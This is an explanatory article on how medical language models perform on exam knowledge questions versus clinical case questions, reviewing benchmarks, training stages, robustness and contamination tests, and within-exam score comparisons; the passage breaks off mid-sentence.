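# Medical language models on knowledge questions and on clinical cases

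## Knowledge questions, case questions and medical language models

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers began testing them on medicine early, because doctors already sit exams with thousands of published questions and agreed answers. Models answer the short factual questions in those exams well. Many studies report weaker results when a model has to analyse a particular patient's case or read a long clinical text, and they often find the same weakness in models trained specially for medicine. A common explanation is that the training data contained a lot of textbook knowledge but few real cases.

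### Two kinds of question

The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a US organisation that develops questions for the medical licensing exam, teaches its question writers to distinguish recalling a fact from applying knowledge. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with one topic in two forms, roughly as follows.

| Knowledge question | Case question |
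|---|---|
| A woman has a venous thromboembolism (a blood clot that formed in a vein). What is the most appropriate treatment? | A 47-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and her left leg hurts when she walks. She flew home from Europe yesterday, a ten-hour flight. She takes an oral contraceptive and no other medicine. Her vital signs are normal. Her left calf is over 2 cm bigger than her right. What is the most appropriate treatment? |

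A knowledge question is a short question about a medical fact. The example in the left-hand column mentions a woman, but nothing about her affects the answer. A case question describes a patient, and answering it requires applying medical knowledge to that patient's findings. Exam writers call the short description a vignette.

Both questions have the same answer, the treatment for a clot. To reach it from the vignette, a test-taker first has to pick out the findings that matter, because nobody names the disease. These include the long flight, the contraceptive and the swelling in one calf, but not the continent she flew from. The test-taker then has to weigh the findings. Breathlessness and a sore leg each have dozens of causes, but together, in someone who has just sat still for ten hours, they suggest a clot in the leg that has partly travelled to the lungs. Finally, the test-taker has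 to commit to an answer before any scan has confirmed the diagnosis.

Billings and colleagues build that uncertainty into the answer options. In another of their examples, a 32-year-old man develops spreading weakness shortly after a respiratory infection, and all five options are diseases that could cause weakness. The wrong options are possible but less likely than the right one. The number of steps also depends on what the examiner asks. A diagnosis follows directly from the findings. Choosing a treatment requires making the diagnosis first, and explaining how the treatment works adds another step. A model that can recall every fact about blood thinners could still answer incorrectly because it misdiagnosed the patient with a muscle strain.

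Exam vignettes are tidier than real cases. Billings and colleagues warn question writers against following real cases too closely, because they often have atypical features that confuse test-takers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, use a more demanding definition of clinical reasoning, which includes tracking an illness as it changes and making decisions under uncertainty. No single exam question requires every step of case analysis in this fuller sense, which runs from a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment.

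A question that mentions a patient does not necessarily test reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy groups. One of their knowledge-heavy examples describes a patient with suspected rabies but only requires naming the test to run on a scraping from the eye. Another example gives a paragraph of history and blood results for a woman with plain signs of diabetes, then asks which screening test detects kidney damage. A medical expert labeled that question as knowledge, but the automatic classifier used for the sorting labeled it as reasoning.

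Experts also disagree about which questions test knowledge and which test reasoning. When a second expert relabelled 100 questions, 79 of the new labels matched the original expert labels. A rule based only on the number of words in a question did almost as well, with 72% correct. The disagreement between experts means that any measured gap between knowledge and reasoning includes some error from how the questions were sorted.

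### Cases, long texts and open answers

The word-count rule works because case questions tend to be longer than knowledge questions. Demanding case tests often omit the answer options as well. People often confuse these differences, but a patient description, a long text and an open answer are separate properties of a test, and each could lower a model's score on its own.

An ordinary exam vignette has a patient but nothing else from that list. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MedQA benchmark. Its US questions average about 117 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the longest has 530, about a page. Every question has four answer options.

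Questions that don't involve a patient can also call for open answers. For *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) collected 3,375 health questions that people commonly search for online. The model has to write its own answers, which experts then judge. A long text can also come with a trivial question, such as what the potassium level was on a certain date in a long patient file. Fan and colleagues built a test from MIMIC-III, a research database of electronic health records, which are the notes, results and orders that a hospital stores about each patient. For each task, the model gets only the information that staff had at that stage of the stay. One task, writing the patient's discharge instructions, combines a case, a hospital record and an open answer. Another task, predicting which hospital service will take the patient, has a single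 correct label.

In the review *Application of large language models in medicine*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues concluded that medical models perform poorly on tasks without preset options. Those tasks also differ from exam questions in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lack of options causes the poor performance. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests the effect of the options more directly by posing the same medical questions with and without them.

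Even that design depends on well-written questions. Billings and colleagues tell question writers to cover the answer options and check that a knowledgeable person could still answer. A question like "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails this check, so it can't be asked as an open-ended question.

### How developers make a medical model

Every language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous quantity of general text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as general linguistic competence and broad world knowledge. A general-purpose model has had no special training for medicine. A specialised medical model usually begins as a general-purpose model, called its base model, and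 then goes through some or all of three further stages.

- **Continued pretraining** keeps the task of predicting the next token and switches to medical text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications*, list typical material: the more than 36 million entries of PubMed, an index of biomedical research; 3.4 million Chinese conversations between patients and health professionals; and 200 million clinical notes from the University of Florida's health system.
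- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. MedAlpaca, an early medical model, had over 160,000 such pairs. Exams supply many of them. The fine-tuning set for HuatuoGPT-o1, a later model, held 20,000 examples from MedQA and another exam benchmark, MedMCQA, with worked reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model produce its own answers and adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward, for instances where it picked the correct option.

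The terminology is not entirely consistent. Liu and colleagues use "supervised fine-tuning" for further next-token training on medical text, which most others would call continued pretraining. They also count as medical models some general-purpose models that were given carefully written instructions but no medical training.

Specialised models also differ widely in how much medical training they receive. The text-only version of Google's MedGemma with 27 billion parameters was specialised only through post-training, the stages after pretraining, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). *MedGPT-oss* (2026) reports about 8 hours of pretraining, 240 of an intermediate stage and 86 of fine-tuning with some 7 million examples, all on eight processors. *Sage-Med* (2026) describes continued pretraining, three supervised stages and then reinforcement learning, tested on two base models.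 One rose from 61.26 to 62.02 points and the other from 56.95 to 59.30. The model that started with the higher score still led after training, so a specialised model's score reflects its base model as well as its medical training.

For the argument about missing cases, the kind of text matters more than the stage. Didactic data, such as textbooks, present medical knowledge without describing a patient, while clinical data concern particular patients. Fan and colleagues count both hospital records and exam questions with vignettes as clinical data, so a model can be trained on plenty of "clinical" data that includes few real records.

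The length of text a model can handle is also limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, counting the instructions, the patient's record and the answer in progress. In 2020 Jin and colleagues had to cut the textbook passages they supplied so that passages, question and option fitted into 512 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a window of at least 128,000 tokens for the base model of MedGemma, and *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) lists the same figure for MedGemma itself. Google's earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted millions, and *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a medical version for long health records. A large window lets a long record fit, but whether the model makes good use of all of it has to be tested. The developers of MedGPT-oss, for example, extended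 its window to 131,072 tokens but trained on sequences of at most 32,768.

### What the exam benchmarks contain

Four collections of questions come up again and again in this literature.

| Benchmark | Source | Questions | Typical question | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | US licensing exam and mock tests | 12,723 | Vignette of about 117 tokens | Four options |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | 193,155 | A single sentence of about 13 tokens | Four options |
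| PubMedQA | Research articles | 1,000 with expert labels | Research question plus an abstract of about 240 words | Yes, no or maybe |
| CMExam | Chinese licensing exam | 68,119 | Mostly medical fundamentals | Five options |

MedQA also has 34,251 questions from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan, but in papers "MedQA" usually means only the US part. Jin and colleagues checked 100 questions from each exam and found a patient case in 98 of the US questions, 25 of the mainland Chinese and 31 of the Taiwanese. Although almost every US question describes a patient, the classifier that Thapa and colleagues built rated only 65% of the US test questions as reasoning-heavy, so about a third mainly test recall.

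Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) assembled the Indian collection, *MedMCQA*, from 21 medical subjects. A typical question is which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. Thapa and colleagues sorted a set of MedMCQA questions and rated 91.5% of them as knowledge-heavy, so it is the closest of the four to a pure knowledge test.

PubMedQA fits neither category, because its questions require interpreting a study's results rather than recalling a fact or judging a patient. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards. They removed the conclusion from each abstract, so the model has to infer the answer from the reported results. In a sample of 200 questions, nearly all required reasoning about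 numbers. Thapa and colleagues' classifier, which had learned its two categories from clinical exam questions, nonetheless put 95.8% of PubMedQA under knowledge.

Researchers have compiled several question sets from the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) presents one drawn from past papers on the internet. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight*, used 494 questions from the August 2022 exam, where the pass mark is 60%. They divided the questions into "medical knowledge" and "case analysis". The case analysis questions are multiple-choice with five options and do not require working through a case from first findings to treatment. The reported percentages correspond to 181 knowledge questions and 313 case questions, so about 63% were case questions, compared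 with a quarter in Jin and colleagues' mainland sample. Depending on the question set, a score on the Chinese exam can therefore reflect mostly factual knowledge or mostly performance on cases.

Averages across benchmarks give more weight to recall than to reasoning. Of the questions that Thapa and colleagues sorted, 32.8% were reasoning-heavy, and a third came from one benchmark, MedMCQA.

### The argument in six claims

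With these terms, the argument about medical language models comes down to six claims.

1. **Models do well on knowledge questions.** Exam scores are the main evidence, though a MedQA score mixes facts with cases.
2. **They do worse on case questions.** Thapa and colleagues report lower accuracy on reasoning-heavy questions for models of 2025. Wu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did slightly better on cases than on facts when it worked unaided.
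3. **They do worse on long clinical texts.** A fair test has to vary the length while the question stays the same.
4. **Special medical training does not cure this.** The informative comparison is between a specialised model and its own base model.
5. **Missing clinical cases in the training data are the cause.** Fan and colleagues write of a "knowing-doing gap", in which better recall does not reliably carry over to clinical reasoning. Experiments bear on the cause only if they change the kind of training data and hold the amount fixed.
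6. **So developers and hospitals must test models on cases before using them in care.**

The argument for testing models on clinical cases requires only that knowledge scores be a poor guide to performance on patients, whatever the reason. If the reason turns out not to be a lack of cases in the training data, that argument still holds, but the main argument for the usual remedy of adding more patient records to the data does not.

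The claims about performance also go out of date quickly. Most published tests used models from 2023 to 2025, and *From Small to Large* reports that today's small models score as well as large ones did a few years ago. A weakness measured in 2023 may have since disappeared, or may now appear only in harder cases.

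## What a high score on medical exam questions shows

Language models' scores on medical exams rose from failing to near-perfect in about four years. In 2022 the best fine-tuned model scored 50.3% on MedQA, where a human candidate needs about 60% to pass. That December, Singhal and colleagues reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.1%, about level with the 87% that *From Small to Large* lists for human experts.

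The newest scores are close to the maximum. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 configurations of text-generating models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 1,233 right (96.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 1,232. Nine more configurations scored between 94.1% and 95.5%. The margin of error for the top scores is about one percentage point either way, so the test can no longer rank the leading models. On Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, the top 13 of 95 models were within 1.4 points of each other in April 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases. Scores on other exams are similar. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four 2025 models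 on the Japanese national exam, with no significant difference between any two.

The way researchers run the test can easily change a model's score by more than the gap between top models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% in *From Small to Large*, 83.8% in Freyer and colleagues' run and 43.3% on the Vals AI leaderboard. The three runs used different prompts, and Vals AI drew its own sample of questions.

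Researchers have questioned what these scores mean since the first ones were reported. Singhal and colleagues also had clinicians assess Flan-PaLM's long answers to ordinary health questions. The clinicians judged 61.9% of them to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians.

### The same questions without the options

A multiple-choice score counts only correct letters, and a model can pick the right letter by working out the answer, ruling out poor options, recognising the right wording, or having seen the question before. *From Small to Large* tested how much the options help by giving twelve models 2,576 questions with and without them, with another model grading the free-text answers. Without options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% overall and from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest without options,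 dropped from 94.7% to 76.5%.

Some of the 31-point average drop has nothing to do with knowledge, so it probably overstates how much the options help. Some questions depend on their options, and a free answer can be medically sound yet differ from the one in the key. The models also wrote much less without options. The recorded token counts for MedGemma 27B average roughly 1,600 per question with options and 180 without, and the second figure includes the question itself. It therefore answered the open questions with almost no written working, and its score fell by 37.6 points, more than that of any general-purpose model.

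### Questions about an organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues created questions whose answers no model could have learned. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Each model then used its own textbook to write four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam, producing sets of 264 and 224, and translated them into French. The main test gave 14 models the questions without the textbooks.

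Two physicians who had recently taken part of the US exam tried 100 of the English questions, and both scored 27%, about what guessing would yield. The models averaged 63.8%. GPT-4o scored highest, with 74% and 72% on the two English sets, and even Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 59% and 54%.

To find out how, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, the options without the question. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 70.1% with the full question. In its written reasoning, it sometimes made up facts about the organ, sometimes assumed that the invented diseases behave like real autoimmune ones, and sometimes used exam technique, such as preferring a very specific option when the others were generic.

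A careful reader can infer much of the answer to one of the published questions. A man who works night shifts, drinks, eats badly and takes no exercise is in hospital with mood swings and tremors. The correct option combines a laboratory test and an invented supplement with exercise, giving up alcohol, a regular body clock and stress management. A reader can match that list to his habits without having heard of the Glianorex. A doctor might make the same sensible inference about a real illness, but it doesn't require knowledge of the disease. The physicians reported that a large part of the questions tested recall of invented terms, and that they resorted to guessing.

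Practice on exam questions may also raise scores. Meerkat-7B, a specialised model made by training Mistral-7B only on multiple-choice questions, scored 7 and 3 points higher than its base model on the two English sets. Knowing medical facts could not have produced that gain. But the gain is small for tests of this size, and it did not appear in French.

The experiment's main weakness is that language models wrote the questions. The wrong options may differ from the right ones in ways that other language models can detect and people can't. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions, partly to guard against this, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's. This rules out a simple advantage from having written the questions, but not the effect of patterns common to all the models. People wrote the MedQA questions, so a model without the relevant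 knowledge would not necessarily score 64% on them.

Still, suppose a model could get 63.8% of the MedQA questions it doesn't know. If it knows a share *k* of the questions, its score will be *k* + 0.638 × (1 − *k*). GPT-4's 86.1% in 2023 then corresponds to knowing 62% of the questions, compared with 81% if it guessed blindly among four options on the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.9% corresponds to knowing 91%, compared with 96% with blind guessing. Test-taking skill could therefore explain a good part of a middling score but not much of a near-perfect one.

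### When the right option is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked them, 68 questions remained in which this was the right choice. Six models were told to reason step by step and answered both versions.

All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table differ on which model had which drop. The estimates are rough because there were so few questions,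 and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

Picking "none" is harder than seeing that one option beats the others, because the test-taker has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, and wrong options are often possible but less likely. So Bedi and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions and that a model that reasons should score the same on both. Doctors might also do worse on the altered test, but none took it. A score of 43% is still a bad sign for clinical use, where nobody guarantees that the right diagnosis is on the list.

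Models still scored lower on altered questions in late 2026. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 82.7% on MetaMedQA, a modified version of MedQA. The later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14 points higher on the original questions, although the two tests do not contain exactly the same items.

### Irrelevant details

Exam vignettes contain very little irrelevant detail, unlike real conversations with patients. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) added such detail to 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA. They first removed the answer options, so that models had to name the disease themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote ten sentences per case about the patient's hobbies, job or home, and the team inserted them at random points between the original sentences. A clinician reviewed 51 of the cases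 and found nothing in the additions that should affect the diagnosis. Each model answered the original and expanded versions three times.

| Model | Original cases | With ten irrelevant sentences | Drop in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 1.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 2.1 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | 59.1% | 3.5 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | 57.8% | 3.2 | Yes |
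| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 2.4 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | 36.2% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | 34.9% | 5.6 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 9.4 | Yes |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | 28.6% | 6.4 | Yes |

In one case, a 61-year-old man has failing kidneys and mottled purple feet two weeks after a heart catheterization. The procedure dislodged cholesterol from an artery wall, and the fragments are blocking smaller vessels. One of the added sentences mentions that he has just had granite countertops put in his kitchen. Llama 3.1 8B linked the granite to silica and diagnosed a kidney crisis from scleroderma, a connective tissue disease, brought on by silica exposure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the countertops, treated them as irrelevant and got the diagnosis right. The smaller model had enough medical knowledge to connect granite to silica and silica to a disease, but it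 gave a trivial detail far too much weight.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the extra length alone lowered accuracy by replacing the added sentences with blank space of the same length. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy stayed at 39.0%, so the content of the sentences caused the drop. A single irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy to 35.4%, and five lowered it as much as ten. In separate tests, common medical abbreviations and a chattier style each lowered every model's accuracy by less than four points.

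### Leaked test questions

MedQA has been public since 2020, and copies of such benchmarks are common on the web pages that developers collect for training. A model may therefore have already seen a test question and its answer, which researchers call contamination. Freyer and colleagues list contamination as a limitation of their scores but did not measure it. They flagged 108 questions that seem to refer to a picture, which the models never received. The published percentages imply that GPT-6.1 Sol got about 104 of them right. Contamination could explain that result, but the pictures may also have been unnecessary, since nobody checked whether the questions could be answered without them.

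The most direct way to check whether test questions leaked into a model's training data is to search the data for them. Outsiders can't do that for most commercial models, because the developers keep the data secret. Another method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. The model has probably trained on a question if it assigns unusually high probabilities to the exact wording, or on a benchmark if it assigns higher probabilities to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

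The remaining tests use only prompts. In one, a researcher hides a wrong option from a question and asks the model to supply it. GPT-4 produced the exact missing option for 57% of questions from MMLU, a general benchmark that includes some medicine. Wrong options are close to arbitrary, so this rate is hard to explain unless the model had memorized some of the questions.

*From Small to Large* applies two further tests to current models. In the first, each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete the question word for word, once with the name of the benchmark and once without. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better when given the name. On average the name made no difference, and only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording.

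In the second test, the models saw only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed about a quarter of the questions and the weakest 9%. Models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Memory could explain this gap, but so could difficulty, because an easy question is also easier to reconstruct from its options. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

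These results make word-for-word memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the score, but they can't rule out less direct exposure to the questions. A model trained on a paraphrase of a question, or on a forum thread discussing it, could answer correctly without being able to reproduce the original text.

### How much the first claim can bear

A score that falls when the questions change can still reflect real knowledge, because the lower score can still be too high to come from exam technique. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% with the correct option replaced. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 76.5% of MedQA questions with no options, where guessing almost never works. With ten distracting sentences and no options, gpt-oss-120b named the right disease in 79% of cases.

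Stronger models also tend to lose less accuracy. The three largest drops in the Amazon study belong to models that started at about 40% or below. In *From Small to Large*, the average lead of a company's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 points to 13.4 when the answer options were removed, so the usual multiple-choice format understates the gap between them. Size may not be the only reason, because the most robust models in these studies are often also reasoning models. MedGemma 27B only partly fits the pattern. Irrelevant sentences barely affected its score, but it lost more than almost any other model when the options were removed.

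The leading models of 2025 and 2026 do well on knowledge questions and have most of the knowledge that a licensing exam covers. For small models, a multiple-choice score is much weaker evidence of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B passes MedQA with 67.5% but gets 35.1% without the answer options. The general claim that models do better than experts is also too strong. On MedMCQA, which mostly tests facts, the best models in *From Small to Large* scored 83.8%, against 90% for human experts, although misprinted options in some questions lower the models' scores a little. MedQA consists almost entirely of vignettes, so the higher scores on it can't show by themselves whether models do better on facts than on cases.

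## Comparing knowledge and case questions within one exam

Separate benchmarks for knowledge questions and clinical cases also differ in difficulty, language and number of answer options, so it is hard to tell from their scores whether models do worse on cases. Several research groups have run a cleaner test by giving a model a single exam that contains both kinds of question in the same format. The largest gaps between the two scores come from exams with very few questions of one kind.

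### Eleven models on a rheumatology exam

*Evaluation of large language models in rheumatology and clinical immunology* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,829 simulated questions. The questions were bought from online vendors and follow the style of the Chinese qualifying exam for the specialty. Each has one correct option. Most concern basic medicine, related specialties or immunology. Only 44 are in the category "professional practice ability", which simulates clinical scenarios and asks about test results, diagnosis and treatment. Six of the models scored as follows:

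| Model | Basic medicine (517 questions) | Immunology (570) | Clinical practice (44) | Basic medicine to practice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 88.9% | 81.8% | −12.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | 87.3% | 84.1% | −9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 84.4% | 77.3% | −9.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 84.1% | −2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.5% | 82.6% | 72.7% | −11.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.4% | 73.2% | 70.5% | +1.0 |

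Ten of the 11 models did worse on clinical practice than on basic medicine, and the average drop across all 11 was 8.9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models still cannot diagnose patients without supervision.

That is a lot to rest on 44 questions. Each one is worth 2.3 points, and a single extra correct answer would have brought GPT-4.1 level with its score on basic medicine. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain such a score is. For a share *p* of *n* questions, Wilson's formula puts the limits at

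(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

DeepSeek-R1 got 36 of the 44 practice questions right, which gives an interval from about 68% to 91%. The interval for its score on the 517 basic questions is narrower, from 92% to 96%. The intervals don't overlap, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably weaker on this kind of practice question, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 points.

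Running the models again would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from which 44 questions the vendors happened to supply. When Wang and colleagues repeated the immunology section three times with four models, the scores moved by less than 1.2 points. The ten falling scores are not independent evidence either, because all the models took the same 44 questions, and a handful of hard or badly written ones would have lowered every score. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how hard the questions were.

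Part of the drop also has little to do with patients. DeepSeek-R1 scored five points lower on immunology than on basic medicine, and the immunology category tests specialist facts, such as how dry syndrome affects lip tissue. Its immunology score of 88.9% lies inside the interval for clinical practice, so its practice score is not clearly lower than its score on specialist knowledge.

### Larger exams, smaller gaps

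An early German study, *ChatGPT's performance in German OB/GYN exams* (Riedel, Kaefinger and colleagues, 2023), found no significant gap between knowledge and case questions. In February 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 98 of 114 knowledge questions (86.0%) and 39 of 46 case questions (84.8%) from a Munich university's course exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. On questions in the same subjects from the national licensing exam, it got 30 of 39 (76.9%) and 41 of 59 (69.5%), although these counts add up to two more correct answers than the article's text gives. The samples are too small to rule out a gap. On the licensing exam, ChatGPT's true accuracy on case questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points higher to 25 points lower than on knowledge questions.

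Riedel and colleagues also examined why ChatGPT gave 26 wrong answers on the course exams. In 20 of them, it got a medical fact wrong. In four it had the facts right but applied them wrongly to the details in the question, and in two it ignored those details. This shows that wrong answers to exam questions often come from gaps in knowledge, but most of these questions were short and factual, so the breakdown is weak evidence about long cases.

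China's national licensing exam provides a much larger sample. *Evaluating the performance of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the three OpenAI models on the 2020 and 2021 exams. Together, these had 453 standalone questions and 598 questions about described patients, plus some matching questions. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on the standalone questions and 85.1% on the patient questions. GPT-4 scored 76.6% and 73.6%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the patient questions, with 53.2% against 51.7%. Chance could account for the difference between question types in all three models. The patient questions include 194 from sets in which several questions share a patient, and GPT-4o got 87.1% of those right, almost the same as its score on standalone questions.

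In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026) tested both models on 176 questions from Spain's 2024 entrance exam for specialist training. In this exam, by contrast, both models were slightly more accurate on clinical cases than on theoretical questions.

The Japanese national exam allows the same comparison for stronger models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports results for four models from 2025. After correcting an error in its percentages, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on general questions and 96.1% on clinical ones, and two of the four models did better on the clinical questions. The article reports that all four did better on general questions, with GPT-5 at 99.0% and 95.4%, because it divides the correct answers by 293 general and 497 clinical questions, when the two exam papers contained 300 and 493. With the right totals, the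 only gap it reports as statistically significant, Grok-4's, shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.7 and is no longer significant.

| Exam | Model | Knowledge questions | Case questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rheumatology (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% of 517 | 81.8% of 44 | −12.4 |
| German licensing, obstetrics (Riedel and colleagues) | ChatGPT, February 2023 | 76.9% of 39 | 69.5% of 59 | −7.4 |
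| Chinese licensing (Luo and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 76.6% of 453 | 73.6% of 598 | −3.0 |
| Chinese licensing | GPT-4o | 87.4% of 453 | 85.1% of 598 | −2.3 |
| Japanese licensing (*Textbook-level medical knowledge*) | Grok-4 | 96.7% of 300 | 94.9% of 493 | −1.7 |
| Japanese licensing | GPT-5 | 96.7% of 300 | 96.1% of 493 | −0.5 |
| Japanese licensing | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.3% of 300 | 96.6% of 493 | +1.2 |
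| Japanese licensing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% of 300 | 97.8% of 493 | +1.4 |

In the two exams with at least 300 questions of each kind, no model's scores on the two kinds differ by more than about three points. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' 2023 result, in which GPT-4 did slightly better on cases than on facts. The evidence for the second claim is therefore weak on licensing exams. But a model that scores 97% on both kinds of question has almost no room for a gap, so we can't tell from these exams whether harder or messier cases would produce one.

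### Hard questions and questions about patients

On the Japanese exam, difficulty affected the models' scores more than whether a question described a patient. Questions that at least 90% of medical students answered correctly counted as easy, and those that fewer than 70% answered correctly counted as difficult. All four models did significantly worse on the difficult questions. GPT-5 fell from 97.5% to 92.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 98.2% to 87.2%. If an exam's case questions are harder for everyone than its knowledge questions, a model will do worse on them even if it has no particular trouble with clinical cases.

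A physician and a medical student also reviewed the models' mistakes and found three common types. In 32 answers, the model misread an image, often by confusing left and right. In 31, it picked more options than the question allowed. The third type, choosing the wrong next step in a complicated situation, was the only one specific to managing a patient and appeared in just 15 answers.

The widest gap between knowledge and case questions in recent models comes from a small exam in a narrow field. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4 in March and April 2026 on 125 questions from China's qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound. Two doctors also answered the questions.

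| Question type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok-4 | Doctor with 5 to 8 years' experience | Doctor with over 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21 questions) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Single vignettes (20) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 95.0% |
| Linked questions on one case (47) | 89.4% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 76.6% | 93.6% |

Guo and colleagues describe the models as "knowledge giants, clinical apprentices". The first two rows support that description, but the third doesn't. The linked questions are also about patients, and the models did about as well on them as on factual recall. Guo and colleagues suggest that the linked questions lead a model through the case in steps, whereas a vignette presents all the information at once and the model has to find what matters. That may be right, but they didn't present the same cases both ways to test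 it.

The senior doctor answered 19 of the 20 vignettes correctly, so the models may well have a weakness here that exams for general doctors don't reveal. The vignettes may also have been hard, since the less experienced doctor did no better than the models. With so few questions, the confidence interval for 12 correct answers out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%.

### Benchmarks that change the task as well

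Two benchmarks from 2025 show much steeper declines, but in both of them the task changes along with the content.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, built MultiCogEval, which has three levels. The lowest uses ordinary multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. For the middle level, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the same questions, so that the model has to judge whether a statement is true, check somebody else's answer, or decide whether the correct option is missing. At the top level, the model reads the history of a real hospital patient, orders tests and names the diagnosis. To compare the levels, Zhou and colleagues removed the benefit of guessing:

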